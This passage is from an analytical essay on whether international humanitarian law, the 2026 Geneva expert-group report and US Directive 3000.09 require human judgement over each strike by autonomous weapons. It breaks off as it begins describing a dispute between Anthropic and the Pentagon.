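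Asaro's point about values seriously challenges this scheme. If a commander decides what a tank is worth only by considering the particular lives at stake, setting a limit for tanks in general is a different and cruder judgement. In practice, rules written in advance also cover only situations that were foreseen. The crew may have abandoned the tank, or a ceasefire may be an hour away. Schmitt answers that people also fail to handle surprises, and that IHL requires attackers to be reasonable, not perfect. Sassòli accepts that a machine might apply the proportionality rule, but only if it constantly receives new information on military advantage. That condition would exclude a weapon that enemy jamming has cut off for hours.

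Critics also doubt that human judgement is as reliable as is often assumed. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew past two American helicopters over Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, and shot them down. Schmitt cites both cases to argue that a human in the loop does not guarantee correct identification, and Heller cites decades of psychological research on how bias, stress and anger affect judgement.

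The legal question is whose task it is to decide, and these failures are only evidence about who decides better. A court may not let software deliver its verdicts, even though judges make mistakes. Heller argues that better performance matters legally because the duty of constant care in Article 57 would require a state to use an autonomous weapon if it could spare more civilians that way than by sending soldiers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions and a leading critic of such weapons, conceded in a 2013 report (reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook) that such an obligation might arise.

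The same article can also favour human-controlled weapons. The ICRC argues that attackers may have to choose another feasible weapon if it would let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm. Schmitt agrees that an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled one would cause less harm without a military disadvantage or a significant risk to its operator. On both readings, the duty to take precautions favours whichever feasible weapon spares more civilians. It requires human control where that reduces harm, but gives little support for requiring a human decision regardless of the outcome. This leaves open whether a machine's own checks could count towards the duty.

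### How long before the strike a person may decide

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and whether several strikes by one weapon are one attack or many. The ICRC proposes treating each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. It argues first that humans must make the legal assessment, and can make it only before activation because nobody intervenes afterwards. It also points out that the 1996 protocol on mines applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. The first argument partly assumes its conclusion, but the comparison with mines doesn't depend on it.

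On this reading, the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC asks commanders to allow for "reasonably foreseeable" changes between activation and strike, because assessing every possible strike would be impossible. Even an artillery shell can hit a passer-by who appears while it is in flight. The ICRC's standard also fits the proportionality rule, which is based on expected harm. Lawyers would then have to argue about what a commander could foresee.

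The six-hour radar munition shows what such an assessment involves. Its targets weigh in favour of lawful use, because the law classes a military radar as a military objective by nature. The radar's legal status does not change within a few hours, unlike that of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The commander must still know whether anything else could trigger the munition, such as a weather radar at a civilian airport. In the ICRC's view, launching without knowing this would be an indiscriminate attack.

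Military advantage is harder to predict. Suppose the commander launches several munitions to blind the enemy's air defences during a bombing raid. The ICRC accepts that the commander may judge the advantage of each strike as part of the whole attack, so destroying one radar can count for more than the radar's own value. But if the bombers return after two hours, destroying a radar in the fifth hour contributes nothing to the raid. The same civilian harm might therefore be proportionate at the start of the search and excessive near the end.

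Civilian harm becomes harder to predict with every hour after the original assessment. If there is a 2 per cent chance in any hour that civilians settle within range of the blast and stay there, the chance that the assessment is out of date is below 1 per cent after twenty minutes and about 11 per cent after six hours. The true hourly figure would depend on the place, and a commander could bring it close to zero by confining the search to open sea or an uninhabited area.

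Attackers must also cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC infers from this duty that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves. It wants users to be able to watch and deactivate a weapon or, failing that, wants the weapon to have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. If an army has a slower munition that an operator can recall, and using it is feasible, launching one that nobody can recall may break the law. If Sari is right that nobody can fully verify the target of such a weapon when activating it, the launch would be even harder for the commander to justify.

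Even so, the ICRC's reading allows a person to authorise strikes hours in advance, on targets nobody has yet seen, without approving each one. The limits on target, area and time must be tight enough for that person's judgement to remain valid. This reading supports the argument's conclusion only if "evaluation for each attack" can include evaluating many possible strikes at once.

Heller thinks that past practice allows even more. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, pursues any submarine within its range after a helicopter drops it in response to a sonar contact. The CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine, detected Soviet submarines by sound and released a torpedo at any that came close. On land, soldiers fire at areas where they only suspect an enemy. A person doesn't choose the individual target in any of these cases. The underwater examples are weaker precedents because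 there are few civilians beneath the sea. But CAPTOR shows that states have used weapons whose operators made the last human decision long before the strike.

Landmines raise the same difficulty where civilians are present. The ICRC, too, counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. If IHL had always required a person to decide on each strike, every such mine would have been unlawful from the start. Yet states restricted mines in 1980 and 1996, then banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful within limits. A treaty can clarify an existing duty as well as create one, but this history fits better with the view that the general law contained no such duty.

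The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding two rules to existing IHL. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. These additions would be unnecessary if existing law already required a person to choose each target.

### What states say the law requires

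States' readings of the law matter because a treaty's parties can settle its meaning by agreement, and because states' views help form customary law. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts affirmed that human judgement is essential to ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. In 2022 a group of 70 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, told the UN General Assembly that people must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement for the same purpose. The ICRC cites both statements to support its reading. But both present human judgement as a way to ensure compliance, and neither specifies that a person must approve each strike. Australia's position in the 2025 consultation, that control is a means to compliance, is consistent with both statements.

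In September 2026, while the Group of Governmental Experts was finishing its report, Türkiye put a narrower reading on record. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye's delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that accepting the text did not mean accepting that its wording reflected settled customary law.

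Türkiye's statement denied only that the report added anything, so it leaves open how much human judgement existing IHL requires. But it counts against any claim that states agree on a customary duty to control every strike. One state cannot prevent a customary rule from forming, though it can show that agreement is incomplete. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, and gives this as a reason for negotiating new ones.

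### The Martens clause

Some campaigners invoke the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899 and is repeated in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I. It provides that in cases the treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". One might argue that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, that it is inhumane to let machines select people to kill, and that the public abhors it.

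Human Rights Watch wants states to test new weapons against the clause in their weapons reviews. Schmitt objects that the clause applies only where treaty law is absent. IHL now has detailed treaties on weapons and general rules that cover every attack, so Schmitt considers it very unlikely that a weapon could comply with all of them and still be unlawful under the clause. Whether treaty law leaves a gap depends on how one describes the case, because it covers "attacks" thoroughly but has no rule that mentions "machines that select human targets".

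Schmitt's reading may make the clause too weak. The International Court of Justice has called it an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, and the drafters of the 1977 Protocol kept it partly so that nobody would assume that anything a treaty doesn't prohibit is permitted. Many lawyers also use the principle of humanity to interpret unclear rules. Used this way, it could settle disagreements about which precautions are feasible or how early a commander may make a judgement. It would not always support requiring a human decision, because if a machine reliably killed fewer civilians, the principle would be a reason to use it.

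Public conscience is hard to establish as law. Human Rights Watch (2016) drew on public surveys, diplomatic statements and other material to rebut 16 arguments in defence of the weapons. Surveys can show what people think, but governments disagree, and opinion may change once people become familiar with a technology. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* recalls that when the group declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force, it did not claim that any body of law could prove this belief true: "We declared a new principle." The ICRC left both the Martens clause and the ethical objections out of its position paper.

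### The dignity argument

Heyns thought that something would be wrong with killing by machine even if the machine obeyed every rule. He raised the concern in 2013 and developed it in later writings. He argued that taking a life is so grave that a human must decide afresh in each case whether to do it. In his view, a machine cannot appreciate what it means to die or to kill, and an army that lets a machine determine whom to attack treats the victim as an object. Heyns (2017) called this "death by algorithm" and denied that a robot's autonomy is comparable to that of a free moral agent. He accepted that machines might be more accurate than people, so evidence of their accuracy does not answer his objection.

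Heller starts from the claim that machines do not decide. If the programmer and the commander made the decision, people killed the victim and nobody handed the choice to a machine. This answers part of the argument, because it identifies a human who can appreciate the gravity of the killing. But Heyns wanted somebody to consider each case afresh, and a commander who approves a class of targets has not considered each person who turns out to belong to it.

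Heller's comparison with other weapons is more damaging. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. In "signature strikes", drone operators have killed unidentified men because their behaviour fitted a pattern. If killing without individual consideration violates dignity, so do these practices. A defender of Heyns can condemn them all, but the argument then applies to much of modern warfare and gives no special reason to single out autonomous weapons.

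Other writers appeal to the victims' experience. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer more from the prospect of being killed by a machine than by a soldier. Heller points out that the evidence concerns drones flown by human pilots, and that someone being bombed cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Some people might even prefer a machine that feels no hatred and aims well.

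The dignity argument has another problem as a reading of existing law, because IHL does not clearly give combatants a right to have someone consider their particular cases. IHL protects the dignity of prisoners, the wounded and others who are out of the fight, but it lets soldiers ambush enemy combatants, kill them from a great distance or kill them in their sleep. The argument has a stronger legal basis in policing, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

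It may still be a good reason to change the law. Heller admits that nobody can rebut a critic who would reject autonomous weapons even if they saved civilians, because the disagreement is about what matters most. Schwarz and Renic (2025) answered Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, part of a symposium on the article, and Heller (2025) replied in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who thinks autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, still accepts that there would be a strong case for using them if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops did.

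## What the draft international rules on autonomous weapons would demand

If existing law lets a commander authorise strikes on targets nobody has yet seen, any stricter requirement has to come from new rules. The closest governments have come to agreeing on such rules is a report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026. It contains what the Group calls "a set of elements of an instrument". The instrument does not exist yet, and governments have not decided whether it will be a treaty or a non-binding framework.

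An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) *Rolling text* (2025), shows what the members had provisionally accepted by 18 December 2025. The adopted report is weaker on most of the points that changed. A week after its adoption, governments met to prepare for the treaty's Review Conference. Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

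### Which weapons the rules would cover

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together". To fit the description, the system must also be able to find, choose and attack a target without its operator intervening, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

A weapon can meet this description even if a person has specified what kind of target it should look for. But the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described a limit in a session that the United Nations transcribed, a few hours before the report's adoption. He said a weapon is not choosing in the relevant sense if the people planning the attack have picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. For example, if a commander has seen six rocket launchers in a wood and sends a munition to destroy those six, the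 weapon seems to fall outside the definition. If the order is to destroy any launcher in the wood, the same munition falls inside it. In practice, the munition's camera may be unable to tell the six launchers from a seventh that has just arrived.

The words "loss of life" caused more trouble. The main sentence of the December draft did not mention death, and a sub-clause said that a weapon still counted as an autonomous weapon if someone could use it merely to damage objects or injure people. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) lists a change from "death" to "loss of life" among the December revisions. The adopted report includes "loss of life" in the definition itself.

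A government could use the phrase to exempt weapons built to destroy objects. It might argue that the six-hour munition from the earlier examples attacks radars and that any deaths among the crew are incidental. In den Bosch tried to rule this reading out. He put on record that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement, and that the Group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. On his reading, the draft covers the radar munition because it can kill the crew, and a ship's gun because it can bring down an aircraft with people aboard. The phrase then excludes very little, perhaps a drone that only jams radios or drops nets on other drones, or a weapon that can injure but not kill.

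It is uncertain how much weight his statement will carry. Colombia and Ireland treated it as part of what the Group had agreed. Türkiye called the definition merely descriptive and pointed out that it does not prejudge future understandings. A state that wants the narrow reading can therefore raise it again when drafting resumes.

The phrase "operating together" is also new. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari illustrates the old wording with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under that wording the station was not part of the weapon. In den Bosch said that the new words mean the same as the old ones and avoid terms that delegations understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is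 the same. In a network, the sensor that finds a target, the program that checks it and the weapon that strikes it may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which pieces make up the weapon. A state might then have to carry out a weapons review of equipment that is not a weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether the Group intended this.

### Prohibitions

The December draft prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. It also prohibited any use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. Neither prohibition would forbid anything new, because IHL already bans such attacks and weapons whatever the technology.

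Another clause would have banned using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Brazil regards this as existing law, and it mostly is, since an attack whose effects the attacker cannot limit is indiscriminate. The word "anticipated" was useful because it would have made clear that a good result does not excuse a commander who launched a weapon without knowing what it would do. The ICRC says the clause had broad support, but the Group did not keep it.

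The UN and the ICRC want to ban unpredictable weapons as a category, which would forbid more than IHL does. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, either because of their design or because of something that happens during use. For example, a weapon's recognition software might rarely make mistakes in trials, though nobody can explain or foresee the ones it does make. A state might approve that weapon in a weapons review because the error rate is low, but might have to give it up under the proposed ban.

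The December clause that added most to the law on attacks said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. The IHL rules on attacks do not stop a state from building or selling such a weapon. On 3 September, the day before adoption, In den Bosch deleted the clause. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that he did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the report to address the risk that such weapons end up with the wrong users.

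France said the report contains clear prohibitions alongside its regulations, while Cuba complained that the Group had eliminated prohibitions. Both could be fair if the remaining prohibitions only repeat the law of war.

### Human judgement and control

Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons complied with international law. The United States, Brazil and the ICRC used the phrase "control and human judgment" when they described the adopted report. In that order, "human" describes the judgement but not necessarily the control. Italy added that people may exercise the two "directly or indirectly". These wordings leave more room for control by technical means, which matters for any proposal to let an AI overseer supply part of that control.

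In both versions, people need control to comply with the law. The ICRC welcomed the affirmation that people must retain control and judgement in the use of force, but nothing in the delegations' accounts suggests that a person must decide even when a machine would comply with the law better.

Besides the general principle, the December draft listed five practical measures by which states "should" secure control. The table compares these measures with existing law and with what governments reported in September. The middle column contains inferences from the wording.

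| Measure in the December draft | What it would restrict beyond clear IHL duties | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with "assessment of legal obligations by a human" and regard for ethics | Leaving the whole legal assessment to software | Cuba, Ireland and Panama reported the loss of the ethical part |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | An open-ended search, even where there are no civilians | Not among the deletions that governments named |
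| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in the field | A weapon that gives itself a new mission, even a lawful one | Missing, according to France and Norway |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon | A munition that stays armed after its mission in an empty area | Not among the deletions that governments named |
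| A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | Attacks on soldiers, if "objects" excludes people | Not among the deletions that governments named |

Norway said that the report still lists some basic measures of control, so the limits on area and time and the deactivation measure probably remain in some form. Norway also said that several important measures were missing. Panama said the report lacked guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice. The ICRC similarly complained that the report restates general principles and rules without turning them into specific instructions for the people who develop and use these weapons.

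The measure requiring human authorisation of material changes to mission parameters was dropped very late. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining that, as it understood the relevant paragraph, the measure would not prevent a weapon from acting by itself within parameters a person had already authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. By the following week, Norway was listing the measure among the requirements that had not matured in time. The omission is serious because a commander's original assessment is much less useful if the weapon can widen its own search area.

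Even the full December measures would not have banned the six-hour radar munition. A commander could have complied by having a person assess the legality of the attack, confining the search to a mapped area, allowing one strike on one type of radar, and fitting a mechanism that destroys the munition when time runs out. But the measures would have made the commander's choices easier to examine, because someone would have had to set each limit.

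The word "should" weakens the whole list. If negotiators copied the list into a treaty unchanged, a state that ignored a measure would have to explain itself but might not have broken the law. Even where the report says "must", Türkiye takes the word to refer only to obligations that each state already has.

Of the draft measures, human assessment of legal obligations bears most directly on whether a person must judge each attack. The December draft's phrase "by a human" is unusually direct, but the draft did not specify when the person must make the assessment, whether one assessment can cover several strikes, or whether the person may rely on a machine's advice. The last of these is the main issue for AI checkers. No delegation that described the adopted report at the September meeting said whether this assessment had been kept or dropped.

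### Testing and legal review

Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a state following the December draft would have:

- carried out a legal review of the weapon,
- reviewed later modifications that significantly affected targeting or the weapon's expected effects,
- tested the weapon, including with realistic simulations of its use,
- trained its operators and commanders,
- taken steps against unintended bias, including in data sets, and against automation bias.

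Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states that are party to the Protocol to review new weapons, but it prescribes no tests. The duties to test weapons and to review modifications would therefore have added to existing law, especially for states outside the Protocol.

The Group kept a duty of legal review, but Türkiye noted that each state would carry it out "in accordance with its own obligations". A state with no duty to review weapons under the Protocol could argue that the report does not create one. Ireland and France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements. The United States agreed that the Group needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. This is a large gap for weapons that depend on frequently updated software.

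The provisions on testing also lost detail. France listed the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations among the subjects still to be discussed, and Mexico wanted firmer provisions on preventing bias. Under the December draft, states would have had to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the text would instead require that people *can* understand. An army could meet the new standard by giving its operators a good manual, even if they did not read it.

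Several governments regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Brazil said all previous versions had included them, but the December draft did not use these words, although it required users to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. According to Ireland, the chair's draft of 5 June 2026 included them, and on 3 September Armenia was still welcoming the safeguards on reliability. Traceability would have added most to existing law. IHL does not expressly require a weapon to record why it selected a target, and without such a record investigators may be unable to establish who made a mistake.

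### Weapons that target people

The sharpest substantive dispute is over autonomous weapons that target people. In a joint statement of August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, as reported in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

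The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would clearly go beyond international humanitarian law (IHL). For example, an automatic gun might guard a fenced strip between two armies and fire at any enemy soldier who enters. If no civilians can reach the strip and the gun can recognise surrender and injury, its use could be lawful today, but the ban would forbid it. The ban would still allow the gun to destroy an enemy tank, even though the crew would die inside.

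That last consequence looks odd if the aim is to prevent machines from killing people. Defenders of the ban can reply that a tank is easier to classify. It remains a military objective even when its crew are asleep, whereas a soldier on foot can surrender or be wounded, and may be hard to distinguish from a civilian. This defence depends on error rates, so better software would weaken it. Those who think it is wrong in itself for a machine to select a person don't rely on error rates, but they must explain why it matters so much whether the sensor was looking for the tank or its crew.

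Opponents point out that IHL allows armies to attack enemy soldiers by other means. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the negative effects of using force. If that proves true of weapons aimed at soldiers, a ban might expose civilians to less accurate alternatives. The evidence would have to come from weapons that target people in places where civilians live, and results from missile defence at sea would show little.

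The ban would also be difficult to draft. The adopted definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and almost any weapon with a good camera can be set to look for people, so a ban based on capability would cover far more than its supporters intend. If the ban instead applied to the target description a commander loads before launch, it would be narrower, but an army could break it by changing the settings.

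The Group did not decide whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The December draft contained no explicit ban, only the optional measure about "military objects", and the ICRC listed the ban among the issues to be settled in future negotiations. The definition's reference to "loss of life" does not settle the question, because it covers a weapon that kills bystanders as well as one that targets soldiers.

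### The Review Conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva for its Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented this. The parties instead told the Group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

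Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a count of supporters under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same count as including states that are only "open to" negotiating one. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and can decide by majority, reportedly recorded 163 votes for a resolution on autonomous weapons. A vote for a resolution does not commit a government to a treaty, but the figure suggests how isolated the opponents would be without the consensus rule.

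The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September it had praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and had asked for a multi-year mandate, more meeting time, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that IHL already governs these weapons. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the form of control. If each state does so, governments will have no common standard for criticising one another's choices.

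Britain, France and Germany welcomed the September report and wanted the work to continue under the CCW. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for a treaty. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate, but offered to work with others on something that could reach consensus. Germany wanted work on a "meaningful instrument", but its September statement did not specify the legal form.

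China said little in September, but it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. India called the agreed elements a strong and balanced foundation and asked for enough time to continue deliberating. It opposed rules that would impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and warned against parallel negotiations outside the CCW.

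The result satisfied neither side fully. Brazil, Ireland and others had said they would not accept more discussion under the old mandate, and the Group now has to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But opponents of a treaty are not obliged to accept a binding text in 2028. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The title of Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, is less positive. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. In September, its delegate had argued that the Group's time for deliberation was over.

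### What a Geneva agreement could not reach

The consensus rule helps explain the losses between December and September, because a state could demand a deletion in return for accepting the rest. The rule also has an advantage, as Singapore pointed out, because a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed outside it. Supporters of a treaty can answer that some states may comply with a treaty they never signed, particularly if their allies have. They could also negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. South Africa, India, South Korea and Russia all warned against moving the discussion to another forum, though for different reasons. South Africa wanted negotiations, while Russia opposed new restrictions in any forum.

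A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. The CCW has 128 parties, so more than sixty UN members are outside it, and parties can decline a new protocol.

The definition also limits the rules to systems that engage targets without human intervention. In the earlier example, an analyst approves a machine-made list before every strike, so the system falls outside the rules even if the analyst spends only a few seconds on each name. An army could turn an autonomous weapon into a decision-support system by adding someone to press a button, and so avoid the duties on testing and control that the report attaches to autonomous weapons. Sari's point about networks may bring some targeting software back within the definition when it feeds a weapon that needs no approval, but not the software behind the analyst's list. At the September meeting, the campaign group Maat for Peace wanted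 states to regulate other military uses of AI as well.

The United States and China have discussed a broader principle outside Geneva. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. As he described it, the principle would cover decision support as well as autonomous weapons. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". None of these descriptions makes clear whether an analyst's quick approval would count as involvement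 or control.

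## National laws, military policy and suppliers' contracts

While the talks in Geneva continue, the rules that most directly govern a military's use of autonomous weapons are its own. In the United States, the main one is Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense policy that Congress never voted on. Some companies that sell AI to the department have tried to add limits by contract, and one of these attempts led to a court case in 2026.

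### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that engineers must design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The rule covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

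Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and must test later changes to confirm that the safety features still work.

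The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, and lets officials decide what is acceptable. It also exempts cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. Because of the last exemption, the directive may not cover a separate decision-support program that compiles a list of targets for an analyst, though it does cover software that points out or ranks targets as part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

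### Who must approve a weapon

Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

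American policy requires new approvals for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. The policy is stricter on this point than the report adopted in Geneva.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from ordinary testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
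- supervised systems that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous craft on operations, and fire only at objects
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers

The ship's gun from the earlier examples is exempt from senior review because a crew supervises it and it fires at missiles. The six-hour radar munition is not exempt, because a type of radar is a general class of targets, not a specific group that an operator has selected. If the military intended to use the munition only against particular radars that an operator had selected, the munition would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

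A gun that automatically fires at soldiers would also need the review, even if a person supervised it, because the exemptions for defensive systems cover only those that fire at objects. The directive therefore requires extra scrutiny of weapons that automatically target people, which the ICRC wants to ban.

Any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the department to publish it. As worded, the waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The design rule on human judgement and the separate duty of legal review still apply, but the three senior officials no longer have to verify that anyone has followed them.

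Little is known about how the review works in practice. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official asked about this in January 2023 declined to comment on individual systems. Outsiders can't tell whether the review has deterred risky projects or been irrelevant to them.

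### A policy the executive can change

A deputy secretary of defense signed the first version of the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which the department amended in 2017. Another deputy secretary signed its replacement in 2023. With a deputy secretary's signature, the department could also shorten the list of approvals, widen the exemptions or cancel the directive.

The Pentagon does not appear to have updated its definitions of autonomous weapons by mid-2026. In July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they needed an update. But the department's priorities have shifted. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are now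 working to near-term deadlines for it. The 2023 directive gives no role to such a command, so the department may have to decide whether the command will answer to the existing reviewers.

### What Congress has put into law

A statute would be harder to undo, because the department cannot repeal one. Congress passes a defence authorisation act each year, but on autonomous weapons the recent acts mainly require the department to report. The act for 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 also requires the department to give notice of waivers. The department can still change its policy, but these duties make it harder to do so quietly.

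Congress has gone slightly further on nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the act for 2025 is a statement of policy that AI "should" not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and others would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control", but it did not pass.

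For conventional weapons, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. But "authorisation", like "attack" in the law of war, could refer to the launch of a weapon or to each strike.

### The military exclusion in civilian AI laws

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, a duty much like the one campaigners want for weapons. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking), override the output and stop the system. When software identifies someone remotely from their face or another bodily feature, at least two competent people must normally confirm the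 match before anyone acts on it.

The EU AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match does not cover an analyst with a machine-generated target list, because Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble's two main reasons are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. International law does not clearly require a human decision on each strike, let alone confirmation by two people.

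The exclusion depends on how people use a system, regardless of who made it. If a company sells the same face-matching software to a police force and an army, the Act applies to the police version. If the army later lends its own system to the police, the Act also applies to that use. A supplier of a product with both civilian and military uses must therefore build in human oversight features for its civilian customers, and an army may benefit from them too. But the Act does not oblige the army to use those features or train anyone to do so.

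South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, follows a similar pattern. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and energy, must provide for human management and supervision. The Act exempts AI that is developed and used only for national defence or security, and leaves the government to specify by decree which AI this covers. The Korean executive therefore has more say over the limits of the exemption, whereas the EU set those limits in its own AI Act.

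### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American AI company Anthropic makes the Claude language models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

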